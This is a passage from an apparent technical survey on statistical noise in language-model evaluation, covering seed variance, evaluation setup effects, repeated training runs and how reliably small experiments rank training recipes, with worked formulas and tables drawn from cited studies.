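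Even a large number of runs may not distinguish similar agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent software and language model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The AUC scores of identical runs had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

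### Prompts, hardware and test software

Evaluators also make choices that affect every answer in a run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics problems, changing one part of the setup at a time. They first varied the sampling seed and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds. Random variation in the answers alone can't easily explain the upper end, because the standard deviation on 30 independent questions, the number in AIME 2024, can't exceed 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 in their later results is 8.9 points. Each AIME 2024 question is worth 3.3 points, and they recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

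When the same models were run on five computing clusters, one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points, even though each score was an average over several seeds. If each average covered ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference. Switching testing programs left one model's score at 26.6 and lowered another's from 22.2 to 17.7. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual prompt format.

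For agents, the scaffold (the software around the model) can affect scores more than the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. By contrast, different prompts and temperatures gave scores from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. For open models, Epoch AI considers the hosting company the largest source of variation, partly because some hosts cut answers short or return errors.

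In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 agent configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. The amount of information given to the agent in the prompt affected the results more than model size or the time allowed. In 42% of cases, the agent finished some repeats of the same configuration but not others.

Computing resources can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference in scores between the setups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The developers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

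Averaging over repeated answers does not remove the effect of a constant setup. If an evaluator tests version 1 on one cluster and version 2 on another, any effect of the cluster becomes part of the measured difference between versions. Published error bars often omit such setup effects. Those in *VANTAGE-Bench*, for example, cover the choice of test items but not the effect of changing the prompt or sampling settings.

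### Separating evaluation noise from seed variance

Most of these studies use decoding seeds, which only affect how answers are sampled from a finished model. *Jais 3* describes three tests of each model "varying only the random seed", and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) repeats every task five times "with different random seeds". Neither retrains the model. In the main experiments of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the seed is only a label that the code never reads.

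Evaluation noise can still look like seed variance. If training seeds produce a standard deviation of 2 points and sampled answers produce 1.5, a reader who attributes all the variance between single tests to training will overestimate the seed variance by 56%. Answer noise also adds to the variance of the gap between single tests of two versions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some published gains were no larger than this noise. Published results for one family of models showed improvements of 10–15% on several mathematics tests, but the researchers found no significant gain over its starting model when they tested both repeatedly.

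A developer can estimate the answer noise by collecting several answers to each question from every checkpoint and measuring how much the answers to the same question vary. The developer can then subtract this estimate from the variance between checkpoints.

Wang shows that individual answers give a much more precise estimate of answer variance than total scores do. In a simulated test with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers. Estimates of question noise also need a correction, because an average of K answers still contains 1/K of the answer variance. With five answers per question on MATH-500, omitting this correction produced errors of about 70% in the paired question variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

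This shortcut does not work for training seeds. A decoding seed affects each question separately, but a training seed can make a model better or worse at many questions together. Suppose half of a recipe's training runs have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and the other half have a 50% chance. On 100 questions, the scores of randomly chosen runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Treating the questions as independent would give only about 5 points, because that calculation leaves out the difference in accuracy between the two groups of runs.

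Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a test of factual questions, significant differences were more common than noise from the questions and answers would produce. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, they were less common. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts, by contrast, came from three released models, so they give precise scores for those models but cannot show how DeepSWE-preview would have scored if its developers had trained it again.

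## Evidence from repeating training with a new seed

Most experiments that repeat a training recipe with new seeds use three to ten runs. In some, the scores have a standard deviation below one point, but in others one run scores far below the rest.

### Ten pretraining runs of one recipe

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each and the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. Each model learned from the same 210 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested all 210. At each of the 21 stages, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten models' scores, then averaged the results. The table gives this average for some of their benchmarks, next to the standard error that comes from the choice of questions.

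| Benchmark | Questions | Final mean score | Seed standard deviation | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

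Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variance is generally well below the noise from the choice of questions. However, they compare one standard deviation between seeds with half the width of a 95% interval, which is almost two standard errors. If one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the seed matters more than the choice of questions on BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU and MATH, and about as much on four other benchmarks. It matters less on short tests such as COPA and HumanEval, where the choice of questions has a large effect.

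Madaan and colleagues consider the seed figure more relevant for choosing between two sets of training data. Both models answer the same questions, so much of the question noise cancels. Two runs of this recipe would differ by at most 0.6 points on HellaSwag 95% of the time, and by at most 2.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

The format of a test also affects how much scores vary between seeds. In the standard version of MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks a letter. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. In another version, called cloze, the prompt leaves out the letters, and the model's answer is the option whose text it rates most likely. The mean score on this version was higher, at 37.5%, and the seed standard deviation was 0.22 instead of 0.57. One possible reason is that a model that cannot yet answer the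 questions may favour one letter, so its score on the standard version depends on how often that letter is right. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze version for small pretraining experiments, although fully trained large models score higher on the standard one.

They also replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. This raised the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation on every benchmark they tested this way, including from 46 to 382 on ARC-Challenge. But a high ratio does not prove that a measure can detect progress. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the ratio rose from 25 to 255 although the models scored 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. It would be more informative to compare the standard deviation with the gap in scores between a good training recipe and a bad one.

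The spread between seeds stayed about the same as scores improved during training, so Madaan and colleagues suggest that their estimates may also apply to longer runs. Their estimates don't include any effect of data order. Researchers have since varied both the initial weights and the data order for five smaller models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, training each ten times. Most of the 50 runs developed very similarly, but a few were outliers.

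### Pretraining experiments from 2026

In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the rows of a model's weight matrices at right angles to each other helps training. They averaged over seeds for models with 360 million to 3.1 billion weights. They measured loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text, rather than benchmark scores.

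Loss can reveal very small differences between recipes. For the smallest model, it was 2.462 without the constraint, 2.463 with the constraint applied to groups of 8 rows, and 2.467 with groups of 32. Hu and colleagues treat the increase with groups of 8 as negligible and the increase with groups of 32 as a real drop in quality. In a longer experiment, a gap half that size corresponded to about 5% more training. But after fine-tuning, accuracy on other tasks did not distinguish the methods. Two recipes with distinguishable losses may therefore still have benchmark scores that can't be told apart.

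*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* studies whether a short period of training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, makes later training on real text more effective. The researchers trained most recipes once and used three seeds for only two, both with the 3-billion-weight model. For the single runs, they evaluated six checkpoints from the second half of training and called a gain stable if its average exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints. But all checkpoints of a run share its seed, so a gain that was stable in one pair of runs might not appear in a new pair. Stronger evidence is that scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data, each trained separately.

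### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Repeating a later stage of training takes much less compute, so more recent evidence comes from those stages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek. The model has 36 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for any one token. Fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, and the seed set their initial values and the order of the data. At test time the model always chose the most likely token, so the spread in scores came almost entirely from training.

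| Seed | Score | Logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to have a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either number. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the larger effect could require anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per recipe.

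Other properties of the three models hardly changed. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore shifted their focus from accuracy to behaviour. They point out that the language result is at its ceiling and has little room to vary, so reasoning length is better evidence of stability.

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and adjusts it to make rewarded attempts more likely. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to carry out machine learning projects. They compared two ways of assigning rewards, training with three different seeds for each. With rewards based only on the final result, the models succeeded in 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of attempts. With additional rewards for useful steps along the way, they succeeded in 69.2%, 68.0%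 and 68.8%. The standard deviations across seeds are 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the difference of about 21 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a smaller model in *SD-Search*. They trained a 3-billion-weight model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using three methods with five seeds each. Each method's average score over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8 points across seeds. The paper's new method averaged 42.8 and beat an older reinforcement learning method, which averaged 40.4, on every seed. The new method was level with the third, which used a much larger model to prepare the training examples.

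Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, found more variation. They had AI agents choose the data for fine-tuning small models, and used three training seeds per setup. For a model with 4 billion weights, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one, on programming problems, reached 6.9. With that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of the three scores must be 12 to 14 points apart. It is unclear from the description whether the agents also chose new data for each repeat. If they did, the spread includes the effect of different training data.

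Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained two models to write programs, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. The 32-billion-weight model is the largest in this group apart from the two Qwen models. When the reward tests had strict speed requirements, the models wrote fewer slow programs but more incorrect ones. This trade-off persisted across seeds at both sizes.

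### What could explain the contrast

The table summarises the studies that report a spread between seeds.

| Study | Weights (billions) | Repeated stage | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 | Pretraining | 10 | 0.2–2.2 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 36 | Fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 35 | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.6–1.0 |
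| Ma and colleagues | 3 | Reinforcement learning or fine-tuning | 5 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Fine-tuning | 3 | 0.7–6.9 |

Neither model size nor test size can explain why Kirouane and Petrocheilos found much more variation than Yu and colleagues. Their models are almost equally large, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the larger test, with 1,000 questions, while Yu and colleagues made ten attempts at each of 25 tasks.

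Within a single study, scores do vary less on longer tests. Ma and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.8 points on a benchmark with 125 questions and 0.7 to 0.9 points on one with 14,267. If the noise came only from individual questions, the standard deviation on the second test, which is 114 times as long, would be almost 11 times smaller. It was only about three times smaller, and the remaining noise comes from variation between the models themselves.

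The stage of training is a more plausible explanation, although the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues think that fine-tuning on examples generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning does. In their data the spreads are 0.7 and 0.8 points, a difference too small to establish anything with five seeds, and the large spread in Greek came from fine-tuning on examples. How much the runs have in common may matter more than the training method. All of Yu and colleagues' runs started from one model that had already learned to use the tools through fine-tuning on successful attempts, so any luck in that earlier stage affected every run equally. The Greek runs each had to learn a new way of answering from the start.

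The low Greek run also looks like a specific failure, in logic. Its logic score was 19.5 points below the average of the other two runs. If the three parts of the test (mathematics, common sense and logic) count equally, logic accounts for 6.5 of the 7.6 points that the run lost overall. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced a similar swing to a change in how a model answered one kind of question. The model had to judge whether statements were true, false or unknown. When the seed changed, the share of true statements it identified correctly fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had started to answer "unknown". Its results on false and unknown statements did not change. A shift like this can make a model get many questions wrong without any general decline in its ability to reason.

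The smallest standard deviations also seem too small. In Yu and colleagues' test, randomness in the agents' attempts should make scores vary even if training always gave the same model. With 250 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation from this randomness would be 3.2 points if all tasks were equally hard, and 2.2 if half of the variance came from differences between tasks. The observed values are 0.6 and 1.0. Yu and colleagues used the same evaluation seeds for every model, which may have cancelled some of this noise. Three scores can also be close by chance, but that is less likely here because the standard deviations were just as small on a second set of ten tasks.

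### How a small difference grows during training

Training is very sensitive to small changes at the beginning. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to the weights of networks during training. Early changes made otherwise identical runs diverge, but this effect shrank quickly as the changes were made later in training.

A model with one weight w shows how this can happen. Let its loss be (w² − 1)²/4, which has a hump at w = 0 and two equally low valleys, at −1 and 1. Suppose that each training step moves the weight downhill by 0.01 times the slope:

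w → w + 0.01(w − w³)

Near the top of the hump, w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies w by about 1.01. One run starts at w = 0.0000001 and another at w = −0.0000001. After about 1,400 steps they reach 0.1 and −0.1, and eventually settle in different valleys.

Once a run has settled near 1, each step multiplies any small displacement by about 0.98, so the displacement halves about every 34 steps and the run returns to where it was.

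In real models, which have billions of weights and many more valleys, differences also grow where the loss curves downwards and shrink where it curves upwards. This is why Madaan and colleagues' runs could diverge even though the data order was the same, and why rounding errors on different hardware can produce a different model from the same seed.

The two valleys in the example have the same loss, so the runs would produce different but equally good weights. Models trained with different seeds will therefore differ, but sensitivity to the seed does not determine how much their scores will differ.

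### Lucky seeds and lucky questions

A high score from one seed may mean the model is better, or only that it happened to get more of that benchmark's questions right. Jordan (2024) studied this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* by training standard image classifiers many times. Runs that did unusually well on one set of test images did no better than average on another. Different runs made nearly independent errors, and their accuracy on images in general hardly varied.

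Suppose that question i has a probability qᵢ of being answered correctly by a new run, and that the outcomes on different questions are independent. The variance of the score on n questions is then

(average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ))/n

Questions that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variance between seeds. If 9,000 of 10,000 questions fall into those two groups and each run has an independent 50% chance of answering each of the other 1,000 correctly, the standard deviation of the score across seeds is 0.16 percentage points. The best of many seeds would beat the average by chance, and its advantage would disappear on new questions.

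Seed variance, meaning variance between true scores, includes only the part that carries over to new questions. Published seed standard deviations usually also include luck on individual questions. The formula can be used to check whether that luck could explain a result. The average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the mean score, so independent luck cannot produce a standard deviation larger than Miller's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n).

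On HellaSwag and COPA, the spread Madaan and colleagues measured is below this limit, so luck on individual questions could account for all of it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the limit is 0.56 points and the measured standard deviation is 0.87, so a standard deviation of at least 0.66 points must come from runs doing better or worse on many questions together (0.87² − 0.56² ≈ 0.66²).

Ma and colleagues' models also differ by more than independent luck on each question would explain. On 2Wiki, a benchmark with 12,576 questions that require combining several facts, such luck would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.45 points, but the actual standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.5. Runs that scored higher on one benchmark also tended to score higher on others. If a run's results on the seven benchmarks had been unrelated, its average score would have had a standard deviation of 0.4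 to 0.6 points, depending on the method, instead of 0.7 or 0.8. The excess corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.33 between benchmarks. Five seeds per method give only a rough estimate, but all three methods show this excess. Jordan's result for image classifiers therefore does not seem to hold fully for language models trained by reinforcement learning, some of which really are better than others trained with the same recipe.

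Researchers can test whether some seeds produced better models than others by splitting a benchmark into two random halves and ranking their runs on each. If the same runs score highest on both halves, they did. If the two rankings are unrelated, choosing the best seed gains little.

### When scores fall into separate groups

Scores from different seeds can fall into two groups instead of spreading evenly around their mean. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which some seeds produced models that learned the skill and others did not, with few in between. As models get larger, the share of successful runs can rise gradually. But someone who trains only one model of each size may see no progress at first and then a sudden jump, because each run lands in one group or the other.

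If a share f of runs scores h and the rest score l, the mean and variance are

mean = f·h + (1 − f)·l

variance = f(1 − f)(h − l)²

Suppose that failed runs score 40 and successful ones score 80. If 20% succeed, the mean is 48 and the standard deviation is 16, but no run scores 48. The usual 95% range, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from 17 to 79. Most scores in that range never occur, and the range excludes the successful runs. If a larger model raises the success rate to 80%, the mean rises to 72 and the standard deviation stays at 16. A reader can't tell from either figure that successful runs are more common but score no higher than before. Reporting how often runs fall short, as Choi and colleagues advise, would help, as would reporting the typical score in each group.

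The three Greek scores may belong to two such groups. If three scores came from a single bell curve, two would be this close together, relative to the distance to the third, only about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence for two groups, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the pattern as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, but one failure in three runs is compatible with failure rates from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval).

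Small experiments can easily miss failures. If a recipe fails one time in five, there is a 51% chance that three runs all succeed and a 33% chance that five do. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The studies with standard deviations below one point may have used recipes that never fail, or none of their runs may have failed by chance. In Wang and colleagues' study, the 6.9-point standard deviation on programming problems could come from one bad run about 12 points below two similar ones, or from three scores spread evenly over 14 points.

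### What repeated training costs

The amount of computation needed to repeat a run depends mainly on the training stage. The table shows each run's total processor-hours, so eight processors working for ten hours count as 80. The comparison is approximate because the processors differ in speed.

| Training | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 35 billion weights (Yu and colleagues) | 32–36 hours on H200 processors |
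| Reinforcement learning, 3 billion weights (Ma and colleagues) | 82–95 hours on H800 processors |
| Pretraining, 3 billion weights, 21 billion tokens (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining*) | 1,136 hours on A100 processors |

The first figure covers only the training updates, while the second also includes testing and setup. This may partly explain why the larger model looks cheaper.

The compute needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. On that basis, each of Madaan and colleagues' runs would take about 26,500 A100 hours, and all ten would take 265,000. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* notes that developers often pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens. A single 7-billion-weight run on ten trillion tokens would take about 1.3 million A100 hours, and the leading models are much larger.

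Hardly any published experiments repeat training at the size of the current leading models. Among the experiments described here, the largest models pretrained from scratch more than once have 7 billion weights. Above that size, researchers have repeated only later stages, such as the midtraining of the larger Olmo 3 model, where the two runs differed by 1.3 points on mathematics tests.

Developers of leading models could afford to repeat the later training stages more often than pretraining, but this would measure only part of the seed variance. For Chang and colleagues' small models, repeating only post-training would have missed 62% of that variance.

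## Experiments that vary the recipe and the seed together

A standard deviation of two points between seeds is a serious problem if recipes differ by one point, but a minor one if they differ by twenty. Developers can't learn which case applies from experiments that repeat a single recipe. Climate scientists make this kind of comparison by running several models several times each, and some AI researchers have now done the same with training recipes.

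### Twenty-five recipes with three pretraining runs each

DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, is a collection of language models, each trained on one of 25 selections of text, or recipes. Some recipes use different sources, while others filter the same source differently or mix two sources. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three models with 1 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in the seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order.

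Chang and colleagues applied the same safety training to each of these 75 models twice, with different seeds, which produced the 150 models behind the nested-design figures given earlier. They sent every model 3,212 harmful requests, 20 times each. The score is the percentage of responses that were not refusals, so lower is better. Because the design repeats both stages of training for every recipe, it can separate four sources of variation.

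| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.5 | 51% |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 31% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 18% |
| Sampling of answers | 0.15 | about 0.1% |

Sampling noise is close to zero because each score is based on more than 64,000 answers. The two stages of training together account for about as much variance as the recipe does.

The recipe's share of the variance is much less certain than it looks in the table, with a 95% interval from 13% to 72%, largely because of one recipe. Models trained on that recipe failed to refuse 66.4% of the time on average, while the averages for the other 24 recipes lie between 46.4% and 57.6%. The variance among all 25 averages is 15.4, of which about 3.2 remains from variation between training runs, so the recipes contribute 12.2. Excluding the outlier reduces that contribution to 4.5, the standard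 deviation between recipes from 3.5 to about 2.1 points, and their share of the variance from 51% to about 28%.

The division also depends on the prompts and on which model grades the answers. Chang and colleagues used the language model WildGuard for the main grading and repeated the analysis with another grader, Qwen3Guard, and with harmless prompts that a model should answer.

| Prompts and grader | Recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
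|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Harmful, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The pretraining run clearly contributes more variance than the post-training seed only on the harmless prompts. On harmful requests, the 95% interval for the difference between the two includes zero with either grader.

WildGuard also missed many refusals. Labels by two of the researchers suggest the true average was about 28%, whereas WildGuard's labels gave 53%. Correcting for this hardly changes the shares, but a "point" on this scale is not quite a percentage point of real behaviour.

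### How often one run picks the wrong recipe

Researchers often train one model on each of two datasets and keep the dataset that scores better. Chang and colleagues checked how often this would pick the wrong one, judging each recipe by the average score of its six models. For every pair of recipes, they compared each model from one with each model from the other. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' averages. The rate was 45% for recipes less than a point apart and 0.6% for those at least eight points apart.

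A short formula shows how averaging would help. Suppose that the recipe means follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_R, and that the measured score of a recipe has standard error σ_e. Two randomly chosen recipes then come out in the wrong order with probability

arctan(σ_e/σ_R)/π

with the angle in radians. If the two standard deviations are equal, this is one in four. The standard error for a single model is 3.44 points, close to the 3.5 points between recipes, so the formula gives about 25%, near the observed rate.

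| Pretraining runs | Post-training runs of each | Standard error (points) | Wrong order, σ_R = 3.5 | Wrong order, σ_R = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 22% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 16% | 24% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.99 | 9% | 14% |

The last column uses the spread without the outlier, which better describes a choice between two typical recipes. Even with three pretraining runs of each, a researcher would pick the worse recipe about a quarter of the time. Many of those mistakes would matter little, because recipes ranked in the wrong order tend to have similar means.

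In this study, a pretraining run took about 745 processor-hours, and post-training took about 30. For those running times, the formula for nested designs gives a recommended ratio of about four post-training runs per pretraining run.

### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether listing the seed lets other researchers reproduce a model. They retrained one of the DataDecide models twice from its own seed, using the original code and data on their own hardware. The initial weights and the order of the data matched the original exactly.

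In a separate test, runs with the same seed on the same machine differed slightly after one training step, in at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and don't always add in the same order, so rounding errors differ from run to run. Training magnified these differences until, by the end, the distance between a rerun's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

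The models' behaviour diverged almost as much. The researchers correlated the non-refusal rates of every pair of models across the harmful prompts, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| The same recipe and pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
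| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a shared run. On harmless prompts, models from same-seed runs were slightly less alike than models from different-seed runs. The researchers also trained runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and neither made the models measurably more alike.

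Total scores are harder to compare because so few reruns exist. In one test with a smaller model with 150 million weights, the rerun's benchmark average differed from the original's by 1.3 seed standard deviations. Two runs with unrelated seeds would typically differ by 1.4.

Small experiments on ordinary processors can be reproducible. *Memory or a Clock?* reports that six tiny agents, retrained from their original seeds on one laptop, ended up with exactly the same weights each time. For large models on graphics processors, however, "seed variance" is better understood as variance between runs, because repeating a run with the same seed may change the result nearly as much as changing the seed. That variation also limits what researchers can gain from giving two recipes the same seed.

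The recipe has little influence on which prompts a model fails to refuse. Averaged over all 25 recipes, the correlation between models is 0.811 when they come from different runs of one recipe and 0.779 when they come from different recipes. Yet the recipe accounts for half the variance in the total score. Two runs can therefore fail on noticeably different prompts and still have similar totals, because many of the differences cancel out.

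### Comparing recipes that are nearly as good as each other

In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduce a small language model that cleans web pages for pretraining. To compare it with UltraX, an earlier cleaning method, they trained a model with 400 million weights five times on each method's output. The score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

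Over five runs each, ReScraper averaged 15.4 and UltraX averaged 14.2, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.36. The worst ReScraper run (14.8) scored higher than the best UltraX run (14.5). The 1.2-point gap is about three seed standard deviations, so five runs of each were enough to establish it.

The strongest competitor at this size was FineWeb, a set of hand-written filtering rules, whose single run scored 0.7 points below ReScraper's. If FineWeb's seed variance is similar, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.0 points 5% of the time, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be luck.

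At 1.4 billion weights, ReScraper led UltraX by 1.2 points, with one run each and no estimate of seed variance. The researchers had compared several configurations of ReScraper at this size and kept the one with the highest score, 27.3. The others scored between 25.4 and 26.6. Some of the chosen configuration's lead over the others is probably chance, and so is part of its lead over UltraX. ReScraper also came first at 400 million and 2.8 billion weights, which is better evidence that the method works.

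In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared models that were even more alike. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into separate features, which researchers hope to interpret one by one. Chanin trained four variants that differ in a single setting, with three seeds each, and scored nine snapshots from every run on 34 quality measures. For each measure, Chanin then divided the variance in scores among the variant, the seed and the snapshot.

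The variant's share exceeded 20% on only seven of the 34 measures. Four of those seven are basic measures, mostly of how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the original activity. On nine of the 34, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Chanin points out that this is fewer than the roughly 13 expected if every winner were random.

Even the count of seven may be slightly too high. Chanin set the 20% threshold by simulating noise that is independent in every snapshot, but a lucky seed can raise all the snapshots from a run together. Averaging over three seeds leaves a third of that variance in the variant means. On one measure, the variant's share is 15%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a real difference, and the seed's share is 68%. Seeds alone would be expected to give four identical variants a share of about 23% on that measure.

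The same check casts doubt on one of the seven differences. For a measure called RAVEL disentangle, the variant's share is 25% and the seed's is 26%, which would happen by chance about one time in ten if the variants were identical. For the other six, the seed's share is 9% or less, so those differences are probably real.

### Using one run's fluctuations instead of new seeds

Training every recipe several times is expensive, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used a substitute, which was how much a model's score varies from one checkpoint to the next near the end of training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied by 1.7 points. Measuring this variation requires no extra training, because the developer only has to test checkpoints that already exist.

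To see whether they reflect seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models of that size with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They measured the noise on each benchmark in three ways: between initializations, between data orders and between the final checkpoints of one run. The final-checkpoint noise predicted the other two well across benchmarks, with an R² of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order. (R² is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.)

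The high R² values mean that benchmarks with large fluctuations between checkpoints usually vary a lot between seeds too, but the two standard deviations can still differ in size. If the seed standard deviation were three times the checkpoint standard deviation on every benchmark, R² would be 1, and a developer who used the checkpoint standard deviation in place of the seed one would plan only a ninth of the runs needed.

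Hawkins and Sutton took a similar shortcut when they measured internal variability from the deviations around a curve fitted to a single simulation. This works reasonably well for the atmosphere because the influence of its starting state soon fades. A long enough simulation therefore passes through warm and cold spells much like those in runs of the same model from different starting states.

If chance events early in a training run leave a model better or worse than others trained with the same recipe, however, all its late checkpoints share that difference. Suppose that two runs of the same recipe score 60, 61, 60 and 59 and 64, 65, 64 and 63 at their last four checkpoints. The standard deviation within each run is 0.8, but the standard deviation of the two runs' averages is 2.8. A developer with only one run of each of two recipes would attribute such a gap to the recipes. The polynomial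 method errs in the same direction when it counts slow climate swings as differences between climate models.

Chanin's results suggest that the variance between snapshots can differ greatly from the variance between seeds. On one measure, the variance between seeds was four times the variance between snapshots, and on another it was less than a tenth. This test is harsher than the one on language models because the snapshots cover most of training, so part of the variance between them comes from training progress. Still, it would be wise to calibrate snapshot variance against a few repeated runs before using it to estimate the size of seed variance.

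### Whether small models predict which recipe is best

Heineman and colleagues mainly wanted to sort benchmarks into more and less useful ones, and checkpoint noise is good enough for that. They divide a benchmark's "signal", the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of models, by its noise, the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints. This addresses the weakness noted earlier in Madaan and colleagues' ratio of mean to standard deviation.

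They then used DataDecide to study decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that small and large models rank in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. This accuracy matters because a developer who can't afford to train a large model on every dataset will usually train small ones and assume that the best dataset will also be best for a large model. Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with an R² of 0.63.

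The table shows how well models with 150 million weights predicted the ranking of models with 1 billion. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The alternative is based on the probability that a model assigns to the text of the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, probability | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
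| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |

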